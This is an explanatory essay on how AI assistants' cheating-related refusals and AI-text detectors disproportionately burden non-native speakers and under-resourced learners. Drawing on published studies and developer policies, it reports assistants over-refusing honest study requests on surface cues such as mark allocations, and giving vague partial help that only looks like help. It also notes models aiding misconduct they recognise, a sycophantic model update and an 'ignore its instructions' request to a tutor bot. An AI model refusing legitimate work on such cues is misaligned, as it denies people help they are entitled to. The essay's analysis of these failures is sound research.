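# Unequal effects of AI cheating refusals on non-native speakers and under-resourced learners

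## What integrity refusals are and how their burden can be unequal

Many students study with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can answer questions, write text and solve problems. These assistants sometimes decline requests that would help students cheat, but they also sometimes decline when nobody is cheating.

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman is teaching herself mechanics from old exam papers that a university posts online without solutions. She has no teacher. She gets stuck on question 4 of an exam held six years ago and pastes it into an assistant, along with the paper's instruction "Answer ALL questions" and the label "[12 marks]". She learned English as an adult, and she adds, "need the full answer with steps, please quick". The assistant replies that it can't complete exam questions for her and offers to discuss the general idea instead.

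An *integrity refusal* is an assistant's decision to withhold some or all of the requested help because giving it might assist cheating. Her case counts as one even though the assistant offered to discuss the general idea, because she asked for a worked solution and did not get one. It was also a *suspicion-based refusal*, because the assistant guessed at her intent from the request, and a *false refusal*, because she was not cheating. Some integrity refusals involve no guess, as when a user writes that he is sitting a test right now, or a school sets its assistant to withhold finished answers from every pupil.

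The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* contrasts checking one's work on practice exercises, which may be sensible self-study, with completing graded homework. The pasted question can be identical in both situations, so an assistant has to rely on *cues* to tell them apart. Cues are features, such as exam wording or a stated deadline, that the assistant treats as signs of cheating.

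Researchers have studied this kind of mistake more closely for requests that look dangerous, where they call it over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains a violent word. Work on XSTest, an early collection of 250 handwritten safe prompts, identified fixation on particular words as a primary cause of false refusals, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that during safety training a model learns to react to the harmless wording around a harmful request as well as to the harmful part. The researchers isolated this harmless wording by deleting the explicitly harmful words from training samples. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests that models rejected were closer to this wording than the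 ones they accepted. Those experiments dealt with harmful requests rather than exam questions, but "[12 marks]" could plausibly trigger refusals in the same way, because it often appears in cheating requests without being part of the cheating.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Unequal treatment occurs when an assistant reacts to who the user is, for example by refusing a question from someone it takes for a foreigner and answering the same question for someone it takes for a native speaker. Unequal effect, usually called *disparate impact*, occurs when a rule places a heavier burden on one group without mentioning that group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, an assistant might apply the rule "do not solve questions that carry mark allocations" to everybody, and the rule might burden some people far more than others.

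Two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry show the difference. In 2002 a bar in a Romanian town turned away several Roma men, and an employee pointed to a sign stating that the bar did not serve Roma. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case, a North Carolina company used a written test to decide promotions. Nobody claimed that the company used the test out of a racist attitude. But almost all the black employees failed to qualify, in a state that had long given black children grossly inferior schooling. The Court found that the test did not measure skills essential for the jobs.

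Some philosophers would not call the North Carolina case discrimination. Young reserves the word for intentional and explicit policies of exclusion. Cavanagh argues that people who object to unequal outcomes are objecting to effects, which causes other than discrimination can also produce. The term "disparate impact" avoids most of this dispute because it describes a pattern without saying whether the pattern is wrong. That depends on whether there is a good enough reason for the rule.

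Direct and indirect discrimination seem easy to tell apart in automated systems. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, counts differential treatment as direct when a system uses group membership as a variable, and as indirect when it uses another variable that correlates with membership. For example, a system that predicts basketball ability from height will tend to score men above women even with no record of their sex, and its developers may not notice.

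With language models, it is harder to separate a response to someone's writing from a response to their background, because nobody specifies which variables the models use. If an assistant is more likely to flag a message as cheating when it contains grammatical errors, it may be responding to the errors themselves. It may also have inferred from them that the writer is foreign and be responding to that. Someone who sees only which messages the assistant refused will struggle to tell which is happening, and the learner loses the same worked solution either way.

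A pattern of refusals can be called a rule even when no one has written it down. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as more like policies than individual choices, because many people with different purposes send similar messages. Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 users behind each message. Of 1,000 people who paste in question 4, some may be in the middle of an exam and others may be revising alone from an old paper. If their messages look alike, they will get much the same reply. The constitution also warns against assuming bad intent unnecessarily and against judging a request harmful by its superficial features.

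### The four factors

How much a group loses to false refusals depends on more than how often the assistant refuses its members. The loss builds up in steps, and one can write it as a product:

**burden = honest requests that look suspicious × chance of refusal × chance of no recovery × loss per unrecovered refusal**

The first factor is the number of requests that contain cues of cheating but come from people who are not cheating. The chance of refusal is the share of those requests that the assistant declines, in whole or in part. *Recovery* means getting equivalent help after a refusal, either by explaining the request or by turning to another source, such as a teacher or a different assistant. The final factor is what the learner loses when recovery fails, which might be one practice question or the only explanation of a topic she would have had before an exam.

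Language models can recognise a request as suspect and still help with it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) compared how often eight language models recognised requests as scientific misconduct with how often they refused them. For the most covertly worded requests, the models recognised 91% as misconduct on average but refused only 33%. These requests really did seek help with misconduct, so the figures do not measure false refusals. The models also refused requests asking whether an action was acceptable about 33 percentage points more often than requests to carry one out, even after the researchers controlled for the user's intent.

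An honest learner whose request is refused may or may not help her case by adding that her teacher allows it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* describes research on cybersecurity requests in which explicit authorisation made models refuse more, and its own tests of legal authority produced the same surprising result.

In this example with invented numbers, groups A and B each send 100 honest requests that look suspicious. The assistant refuses 5 of A's requests, and A's members fail to recover from 20% of those refusals, or 1. That refusal causes 1 unit of harm, so A's burden is 1. The assistant refuses 10 of B's requests, and B's members fail to recover from 60% of those refusals, or 6. Each of these causes 2 units of harm because the answers mattered more, so B's burden is 12.

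An auditor who saw refusal rates of 10% and 5% would want to know why they differ. Suppose the developer fixes the gap, so that the assistant now refuses 5% of B's requests too. Of B's 5 refusals, 3 still go unrecovered at 2 units each, for a burden of 6. An assistant that refuses two groups at the same rate can therefore still burden one six times as heavily as the other. If the developer changed only the refusal rate, the assistant would have to refuse just one in every 120 of B's requests to bring B's burden down to A's.

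The nearest published relative of this formula comes from research on recourse, the steps by which a person can reverse an automated rejection. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, work with a quantity called social burden, which they take from earlier work by Milli and colleagues. For each group it is

**social burden = (1 − TPR) × C**

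where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified people whom the system accepts. The bracket is then the share of qualified people whom it wrongly rejects, and C is the average cost to those people of getting the decision reversed. Equal true positive rates, the paper notes, do not guarantee a small gap in social burden. Nor does it help to compare only the average cost per rejected person. If that average is the same in two groups but the system rejects 1,000 people from one and 100 from the other, ten times as many people in the first group have to pay it. One of the paper's illustrations comes from education. A system advises every rejected student to retake a standardised test, and the advice is cheap to follow for a student who can afford tutoring and several attempts, and much harder for a student who can't.

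Counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard of equal treatment, requires that a model would have made the same decision had the person belonged to another group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that a model can meet this standard and still make its decisions harder for some groups to reverse than for others.

Loss is probably the hardest factor to measure, and an audit of refusal rates leaves it out. Writers on algorithmic fairness have mostly discussed it for other kinds of decisions. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) starts from the observation that a wrongful loan refusal harms a poor applicant more than a rich one. Thomsen calls the underlying trait vulnerability, the degree to which a bad classification harms the person who receives it. Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018) argue in *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic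 Fairness* that a decision is unfair when members of disadvantaged groups suffer more harm for the sake of its social benefits. With integrity refusals, the benefit would be less cheating, and the woman with the mechanics paper would be harmed to achieve it.

The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that a test or rule wrongly flags. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equality of that rate as a measure of fairness, but accepts that where errors are worse for members of one group, a different threshold for that group can be justified and even required. Applied to refusals, this would mean requiring stronger evidence of cheating before refusing a learner who has no other source of help. But the assistant would first have to know or guess which learners those are, and it would be treating them unequally, in their favour.

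The product is accurate only if each factor is measured among the cases that remain after the previous step. For instance, the share of all learners who have a tutor is a poor guide to how many refused learners could find help, since someone who asks a chatbot about an unsolved exam question may be asking because she has no tutor. The formula also leaves out the effort that successful recovery takes, so a learner who spends forty minutes rewording a request in her second language before getting an answer adds nothing to the total. The measure that Barrainkua and colleagues use is better on this point because it counts the burden of correcting a wrongful rejection.

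A low count of requests can also be misleading. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, reports on a survey in which low-income students used AI less than others. A group that sends few requests has a small burden by this arithmetic, even if some of its members stopped asking because earlier refusals discouraged them.

### Two groups that only partly overlap

The woman with the mechanics paper belongs to two groups that are easily confused. A *non-native speaker* uses a language, here usually English, that they learned after their first. An *under-resourced learner* has little access to tutors, worked solutions, responsive teachers or educated relatives who can help. Many people belong to only one of these groups, such as international students with private tutors or native speakers with no one to ask.

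School results in England show how much non-native speakers and under-resourced learners can differ. The Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance* release for 2024/25 reports average Attainment 8 scores, which are out of 90 and cover up to eight qualifications, mostly GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at sixteen. Pupils whose first language was not English scored 2.9 points higher than pupils whose first language was English. Disadvantaged pupils, mostly those eligible for free school meals at some point in the previous six years, scored 15.5 points lower than other pupils. These categories only roughly match the two groups, because many pupils with another first language are fluent in English, and eligibility for free school meals reflects family income rather than access to help.

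Each group also varies widely. The Education Policy Institute (2026), a British research organisation, notes that pupils with English as an additional language range from multilingual British citizens to newly arrived refugees. Those who joined English schools in the last two years before GCSEs were 12.7 months behind their peers in 2025. The Education Policy Institute (2026) also found that White British pupils had some of the largest gaps of any ethnic group between disadvantaged and other pupils at the end of primary school, so disadvantage is not a proxy for being foreign.

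The overlap is still substantial. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, a report on an international test of fifteen-year-olds, found that 41% of immigrant students across 29 countries were socio-economically disadvantaged, compared with 21% of other students. Among first-generation immigrants, 71% mainly spoke a different language at home from the one used in the test.

The disadvantages multiply for non-native speakers who are also under-resourced. In the invented example above, imperfect English could double the refusal rate, while a lack of other help could account for B's poorer recovery and greater loss.

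| Invented group, 100 suspicious-looking honest requests each | Refused | Unrecovered | Loss each | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers with other help | 5% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Non-native speakers with other help | 10% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Native speakers without other help | 5% | 60% | 2 | 6 |
| Non-native speakers without other help | 10% | 60% | 2 | 12 |

Language alone raises the burden from 1 to 2, and lack of help alone raises it from 1 to 6. If the two effects simply added up, the burden in the bottom row would be 7. It is 12 because each extra refusal affects a learner who is less likely to recover from it and loses more when she doesn't.

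Real cases will be less clear-cut. Weak English can also make it harder to explain a request after a refusal, and a shortage of published solutions can lead a learner to ask an assistant about more exam questions. Imperfect English may not raise the refusal rate at all. If it doesn't, and nothing else in the table changes, the bottom row falls to 6, the same as for native speakers who lack other help, and the remaining inequality comes entirely from resources.

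## How an assistant decides that a request looks like cheating

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic both forbid people to use their assistants to cheat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, list "academic dishonesty" as a forbidden use, alongside fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. The entry gives no definition or example. It is at least a year old, since a copy of the policies from November 2025 also contains it, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list it as a change.

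Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a more specific rule that users may not "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". The rule appears in a section on fraud that also covers phishing and fake identity documents. Students do not break it if their teacher permits AI help and they acknowledge that help.

The woman with the mechanics paper breaks neither policy, since she submits nothing and deceives nobody.

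### Why a rule for users does not tell the model when to refuse

Both policies govern what people do with an assistant, and the forbidden act usually happens after the conversation ends. A student might get an essay from Claude on Tuesday and hand it in on Friday. He would not break Anthropic's rule against submitting it until Friday, and he may never submit it. The assistant has to reply on Tuesday, without seeing the course rules or knowing what he will do with the text.

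OpenAI has acknowledged this difficulty for other kinds of misuse. The *Model Spec* (edition of 27 October 2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, says that many things banned by OpenAI's usage policies, such as spamming and scamming, are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour. The violation lies in how people use content after the model has generated it, so OpenAI deals with these cases mainly "at a system level". The passage does not mention cheating, but cheating fits the description well.

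At the system level, companies monitor use and act against accounts. OpenAI can withdraw a user's access, and users can appeal if they think the company has enforced a policy wrongly. Anthropic can warn users, slow or limit their use, or suspend them. It also runs automatic safeguards that block some outputs as the model produces them, though it says a block does not by itself mean that the user violated the policy. People in some fields can apply for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic gives its cybersecurity and life sciences programs as examples. A security researcher can support an application with an employer or a body of work, but someone revising alone at home would probably have no comparable evidence.

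An ordinary refusal in a chat is informal. The model writes that it can't complete exam questions, the conversation continues, and the user's account is unaffected, so there may be nothing to appeal.

A student can violate a usage policy with text that the model was right to provide, given the information available to it. The model needs separate guidance about when to refuse, which it gets in training.

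### What developers train their models to do

In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to assume good faith and not judge the user when a request is ambiguous and some reasonable readings of it are acceptable. In one example, a user types only "legal insider trading". OpenAI marks a reply about lawful share dealing by company insiders as correct, and a refusal because insider trading is illegal as a violation. The assistant should refuse only when the "chain of command" requires it. In this order of authority, OpenAI's fixed rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users' instructions. OpenAI also tells its models not to enforce laws or morality.

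The presumption ends when a user reveals an illicit purpose. The model should then refuse even if it would have given the same information in another context, since helping would amount to endorsing the plan. In OpenAI's example, the model should tell a user the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of 1 metre, but not if the user says they want to get enough explosives to build one.

By analogy with OpenAI's rule on "illicit behavior", the statement "I am sitting this exam now" would justify refusing to answer question 4, but the label "[12 marks]" would not. The analogy is a little uncertain because neither the rule's text nor its examples mention coursework, and cheating in a school test breaks the school's rules but usually not the law.

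OpenAI rewrote the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The presumption of good faith has therefore probably survived in some form, though perhaps in different words. An exam question pasted without context is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

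Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, generally favours good judgment over strict rules because rules don't cover every situation. Anthropic thinks firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be severe enough to make predictability critical, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. It also worries about how narrow rules generalise. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that did not serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A blanket rule against solving exam questions could plausibly teach Claude the same thing.

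Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid "refuse-if-in-doubt" help and treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which favours giving the woman her solution. Imagining 1,000 senders behind each message is less decisive. The best policy for everyone who might paste in question 4 depends on how many of them are cheating and on how bad it is to help a cheat compared with turning away an honest learner, and people who agree on the exercise can still disagree about both.

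Both companies ask their models to lean towards helping when a request is ambiguous, but the models may not always follow these instructions. OpenAI said in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated *Model Spec*, as CNA reported, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a large gap between specification and behaviour, in which an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic although OpenAI's specification prohibited sycophancy. A model can also refuse more often than intended. Training adjusts a model's tendencies across huge numbers of examples, and the over-refusal experiments described earlier suggest that harmless wording can trigger those tendencies.

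### Cues in the request

An assistant can use several kinds of evidence to decide whether a request to answer a question looks like cheating. The user may state a purpose. The text may include mark allocations, instructions to candidates or a deadline. A school may have given the assistant instructions, and earlier messages may show the user working through past exam papers one by one. A browser agent, which operates web pages for the user, may also have a live quiz open, with a timer and a submit button.

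Some of these cues are much stronger evidence of cheating than others. A cue is evidence of cheating only to the extent that it is more common among cheats than among honest users. In an invented example, 1,000 people send exam-style requests and 200 of them are cheating. Mark allocations appear in 180 of the cheats' requests and in 680 of the 800 honest ones, because anyone who pastes in an exam question tends to paste the marks too. Of the 860 people whose requests show marks, 180 are cheating, or 21%. That is barely higher than the 20% in the whole group, so mark allocations are almost useless as evidence of cheating.

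Now suppose that 20 of the cheats, and 4 honest users timing themselves on a practice paper, write that their exam ends in a few minutes. Of those 24 people, 83% are cheating. This cue is far stronger, but only a tenth of the cheats give it. To stop more of them, an assistant has to act on weaker cues, and most of the people who give those are honest.

Models may not weigh cues this way. The most detailed evidence on what triggers their refusals comes from *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, by Meguimtsop and Acuna, which covers scientific research, not homework. They wrote five versions of each of 270 research scenarios. Four asked for help with misconduct, with varying openness, and the fifth asked for legitimate help in the same situation. The researchers gave every request to eight models and, in separate conversations, asked the same models whether fulfilling it would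 involve misconduct.

The models recognised 92% of all the misconduct requests as misconduct but refused only 58%. They refused 85% of the most openly worded requests and about a third of the most covert ones. Meguimtsop and Acuna then had some requests reworded, changing one feature at a time while keeping the misconduct the same. The change with the largest effect moved the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised at least 94% of the reworded requests as misconduct, so failing to recognise it can't explain the difference.

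Because the judgments and the replies came from separate conversations, a model that classified a request as misconduct in one may not have detected the problem when answering the same request in the other. Either way, the wording of a request strongly affected refusal even when its substance stayed the same. If the same holds for coursework, two honest learners could get different replies because they phrased the same request differently, and people writing in a second language have less control over their phrasing. Whether assistants refuse them more often is a separate question, discussed later.

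The choice of assistant also mattered. Among the requests that each model recognised as misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still helped with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%. Part of this gap is out of date, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). But it suggests that people with the same question can get very different responses depending on which product they use.

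### The range of responses

An assistant that suspects cheating can still solve the problem in full, give hints, ask the user a question, decline but offer something else, or simply decline.

OpenAI has moved its models away from flat refusals. It says it changed the refusal style in the *Model Spec* to "safe completion" in September 2025, expecting this to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent. Under this approach, a model gives whatever part of the help is acceptable. This can work well for dangerous topics. Under the 2025 edition, for instance, a model may give a general overview of methamphetamine and describe its dangers but may not supply quantities and temperatures, so a curious reader loses little.

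With question 4, the assistant holds back the part the learner needs. She has probably already met the general idea in a textbook, and she got stuck on the steps. A friendly paragraph about conservation of momentum leaves her where she started, though it may look like help to someone reading the transcript. Such answers also make integrity refusals difficult to count, since a researcher who searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss every case in which the assistant gave a friendly answer that left out part of what the user asked for.

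Hints do not always come from suspicion. In one of the examples in the 2025 *Model Spec*, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and tells it to give hints, never the full solution. The pupil, faced with a problem about the dimensions of a garden, tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve it. OpenAI wants the model to carry on with the hints. It has no need to guess whether this pupil is cheating, because the developer chose the restriction beforehand. (Such tutor modes come up again among the ways to limit cheating without guessing who is a cheat.)

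In the 2025 edition, OpenAI instructed its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This rules out asking "Is this from an exam you are taking now?" and proceeding according to the answer. The models may still ask clarifying questions that help them do the task.

There is a good case for that rule. A cheat can lie, so the question mostly stops people who are honest or who don't realize why it is being asked. It also makes the learner prove her innocence in writing, possibly in her second language. On the other hand, typing "no, it's an old paper" takes a few seconds, and an unexplained refusal could do her much more harm. If an assistant is going to refuse anyway, asking first would probably leave honest users better off. OpenAI's position makes most sense when the assistant would otherwise help.

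### How often assistants refuse honest requests

Few measurements exist of how often chatbots or browser agents wrongly refuse ordinary homework and quiz requests. The nearest figure comes from the misconduct study, in which the eight models refused 2% of legitimate requests, or about 43 of 2,160 replies.

That rate is low, and lower than the models' own judgments would suggest. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked directly, the models classed around one in four of the legitimate requests as misconduct, roughly twelve times the share they refused. The models' tendency to help even with requests they consider suspect protected many honest users, although it looks like a failing when the user is dishonest.

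The 2% figure may not apply to coursework. The legitimate research requests came from people who appeared to be scientists doing their jobs, and the requests contained no marks or exam instructions. Homework might therefore produce more false refusals, or it might produce fewer because a model may treat helping with a school exercise as less serious than helping to fabricate data.

If the rate for coursework is similar, an assistant would refuse 2 of every 100 honest requests that look suspicious, so at most 2 could go unrecovered, however few alternatives the learners had. The invented groups in the previous section faced refusal rates of 5% and 10%, and at 2% their burdens would shrink in proportion. The ratio between two groups' burdens could stay just as large, but both burdens would be small.

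Small rates of false refusal add up for heavy users. If each request carries an independent 2% risk, a learner who sends 35 such requests over a term has about an even chance of at least one false refusal. In practice, the risks are unlikely to be independent. Someone who always pastes in the full exam header, or always writes in the same abrupt style, may be refused repeatedly while most people never are, so a small group can have a rate much higher than the 2% average.

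Developers can also change the refusal rate by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Meguimtsop and Acuna tested two such additions. The first required the models to state, before responding, whether the request would facilitate misconduct or a questionable practice. It raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87% and refusals of legitimate ones from 2% to 6%. The second listed ten principles of responsible research and prohibited the models from assisting with violations. It raised the two rates to 86% and 4%. The researchers describe the extra false refusals as a small drawback. The increase is small in absolute terms, but the first addition tripled an honest user's chance of refusal and the second doubled it.

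### How many refusals fall on honest users

Whether a false refusal rate is tolerable depends partly on how many users are cheating. If 200 of the same 1,000 exam-style requests come from cheaters, and an assistant refuses 60% of the cheaters and 10% of the honest users, it makes 120 correct refusals and 80 false ones. A cheater is six times as likely to be refused as an honest user, yet 40% of the people refused are honest, because there are four times as many honest users.

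If the assistant refuses 25% of honest users instead, false refusals rise to 200. They outnumber the 120 correct ones and make up 63% of all refusals.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that come from cheats, *t* the share of cheats refused and *f* the false refusal rate, then

**share of refusals that are false = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + pt]**

With 20% cheats and 60% of them refused, false refusals overtake correct ones once *f* passes 15%.

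The rates from the misconduct study can go into the same formula. The mix of 200 cheats and 800 honest users is still invented, and the rates come from research requests, so the results only illustrate the scale.

| Refusal rates for cheats and honest users | Cheats refused | Honest users refused | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 60% and 10% | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Invented: 60% and 25% | 120 | 200 | 63% |
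| Study, no added instruction: 58% and 2% | 116 | 16 | 12% |
| Study, ten principles: 86% and 4% | 172 | 32 | 16% |
| Study, assess the request first: 87% and 6% | 174 | 48 | 22% |

Telling the model to assess each request first stops slightly more cheats than giving it a list of principles, but it also turns away 16 more honest users. On these figures the list of principles is clearly the better choice, although counting only refusals of misconduct would favour the other instruction.

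The models classed about 25% of legitimate research requests as misconduct, so the invented 25% is also less extreme than it looks. A developer who made a model refuse every request it classed as misconduct could produce a false refusal rate near that figure. Telling the models to assess each request first moved them in this direction, though false refusals reached only 6%.

The share of refused users who are honest also depends on how many users are cheating. The refusal rates are still 60% for cheating users and 10% for honest ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 users are cheating, as might happen in the summer holidays, the assistant makes 30 correct refusals and 95 false ones, so 76% of the people refused are honest. If 600 are cheating, perhaps because a large online exam is under way, it makes 360 correct refusals and 40 false ones, and the honest share falls to 10%. An honest user's chance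 of refusal is 10% in every case, so a company could truthfully report that nine out of ten of its refusals were correct even though honest learners were as likely to be refused as before.

Nobody knows the true proportion for a message like question 4, because the company usually doesn't see what the user does with the answer, and the university that set the paper sees the submitted work but not the message.

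The count of correct refusals probably overstates the benefit as well, because cheats, like honest users, can reword the request or open another assistant. The wide differences between models suggest that many would succeed. If half of the 120 refused cheats in the first example get their answers elsewhere, the assistant has prevented 60 cases of cheating and wrongly refused 80 honest users. Some of those honest users will find help elsewhere too, but an honest learner who believes the refusal was justified may not try.

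## What AI-text detectors show about suspicion and non-native writing

An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors to catch students who hand in machine-written essays. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* reports a poll in which 43% of US teachers of grades six to twelve said they had used a detector in the 2024/25 school year.

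When a detector flags an honest essay, it has mistaken an innocent feature of the writing for a sign of cheating. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it refuses the woman with the mechanics paper because of the label "[12 marks]". Researchers have studied detectors' mistakes for longer than assistants', and their best-known finding is that detectors made far more mistakes when people were writing in a second language.

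### How a detector scores a text

Many early detectors relied on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. To score an essay, the detector runs a model over it from the beginning and notes, for each word, the probability that the model gave to that word before reading it. It then combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of *N* words,

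**perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)**

where p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second, and so on. (Real models work with fragments of words, which makes no difference to the idea.) A perplexity of 11 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 11 equally likely words each time.

Here are two short sentences with invented probabilities:

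| Sentence | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "The exam was very difficult." | 1/10, 1/100, 1/4, 1/10, 1/4 | 11 |
| "The exam was gloriously merciless." | 1/10, 1/100, 1/4, 1/5,000, 1/200 | 83 |

The first three words are the same, so the last two account for the whole difference. A detector that flags everything below 30 as machine-written would flag the first sentence but not the second.

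Such a threshold catches some machine-written text because language models tend to generate words to which they assign a high probability. But people who mostly use common words also score low. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) explains that second-language learners are more likely to use common vocabulary and simple syntax. For example, a learner may write "very difficult" because those are the words she knows.

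Grammatical mistakes should make a text score as more human, because a language model assigns them low probability. A careful learner who writes short, correct sentences could therefore be more likely to be flagged than a careless one.

### The 2023 study

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven widely used detectors on two sets of essays written by people. One was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by US eighth-graders, who are about thirteen.

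On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays (98%), and all seven flagged 18 of them (20%). Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, and only one essay was still flagged by every detector. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

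These rewriting experiments are better evidence about vocabulary than the original comparison, because each essay's topic and writer stay the same. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, objects that the researchers kept labelling essays "human" after a model had modified them. That is a fair complaint about the term "false positive", but if the rewritten essays count as partly AI-written, the detectors did even worse, since they passed far more essays as human after a model had rewritten them.

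Cheaters could exploit the same weakness. The researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then revise them in more literary language. The revision cut the detection rate from 100% to 13%.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 61% and 5%, even with samples this small, but the TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders differed in more than their first language. People who take TOEFL are mostly applying to universities, so the TOEFL writers were probably several years older, and they were writing for a different task. TOEFL candidates often practise set phrases, which would make their essays more predictable, while eighth-graders may make more spelling mistakes, which would have the opposite effect. Essays from one Chinese forum also can't represent everyone who writes English as a second language.

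Another test by Liang and colleagues partly avoids these problems because it compared researchers writing the same kind of text. They measured the perplexity of the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the team controlled for the papers' review scores. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.035), and the test did not measure how many abstracts a detector would have flagged.

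The study also became dated quickly. Most of the detectors it tested used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and the researchers warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently.

### One study behind many reports

The 61% figure is still widely repeated. In July 2026 *Nature* published an article on AI detectors. Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities* described it as an analysis showing that the tools remain unreliable and may disadvantage non-native speakers, but CELT, the teaching centre at the University of Kentucky, lists it as a career feature. Judging by Qazinform's account, the article drew on earlier studies, and its evidence on non-native writers was a Stanford study of essays by Chinese students, which is the study by Liang and colleagues.

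Two posts on the blog of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, also use the figure. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, cites it to argue that British universities should stop treating detection as primary evidence. Do, who runs an education technology company, opens *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (2026) with it. In all three pieces, the figure comes from a single set of 91 essays, tested on detectors from 2023.

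### Newer detectors on non-native writing

The best recent test comes from applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from nearly 7,500 applicants between 2020 and 2025. People almost certainly wrote the essays submitted before ChatGPT was available, so any flags on those essays were almost certainly mistakes. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those earlier applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence that the rate of false flags was higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

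This study had far more essays than the one from 2023, and every applicant was writing for the same purpose. It still leaves some room for a gap. About 1,580 applicants over the six years reported English test scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, an error rate of 0.8% would amount to about six people, and with so few errors the researchers could easily miss a doubled rate. They could hardly have missed anything like the gap of 2023. Applicants to a competitive graduate programme also write better English than most learners, so the result may not hold for someone in her second year of studying the language. (GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.)

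Detector companies report similar results, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. In Pangram's own test, published in its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the detector flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays and 0.09% of 3,907 other essays by learners. According to the report, an updated version of GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% if a verdict of "possible AI content" counts as a pass. The larger set is more informative, because the 91 essays were by then a well-known embarrassment for the industry and companies had strong reason to make sure their detectors did well on them.

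Turnitin reported that its own detector, which many universities use, showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below the company's recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

Independent tests of Turnitin have found few false positives but provide little evidence about the effect of language. In *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, Luckhurst (2026) describes a test of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of the fully human ones. Another study, cited by Do, found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments. That result is encouraging but compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

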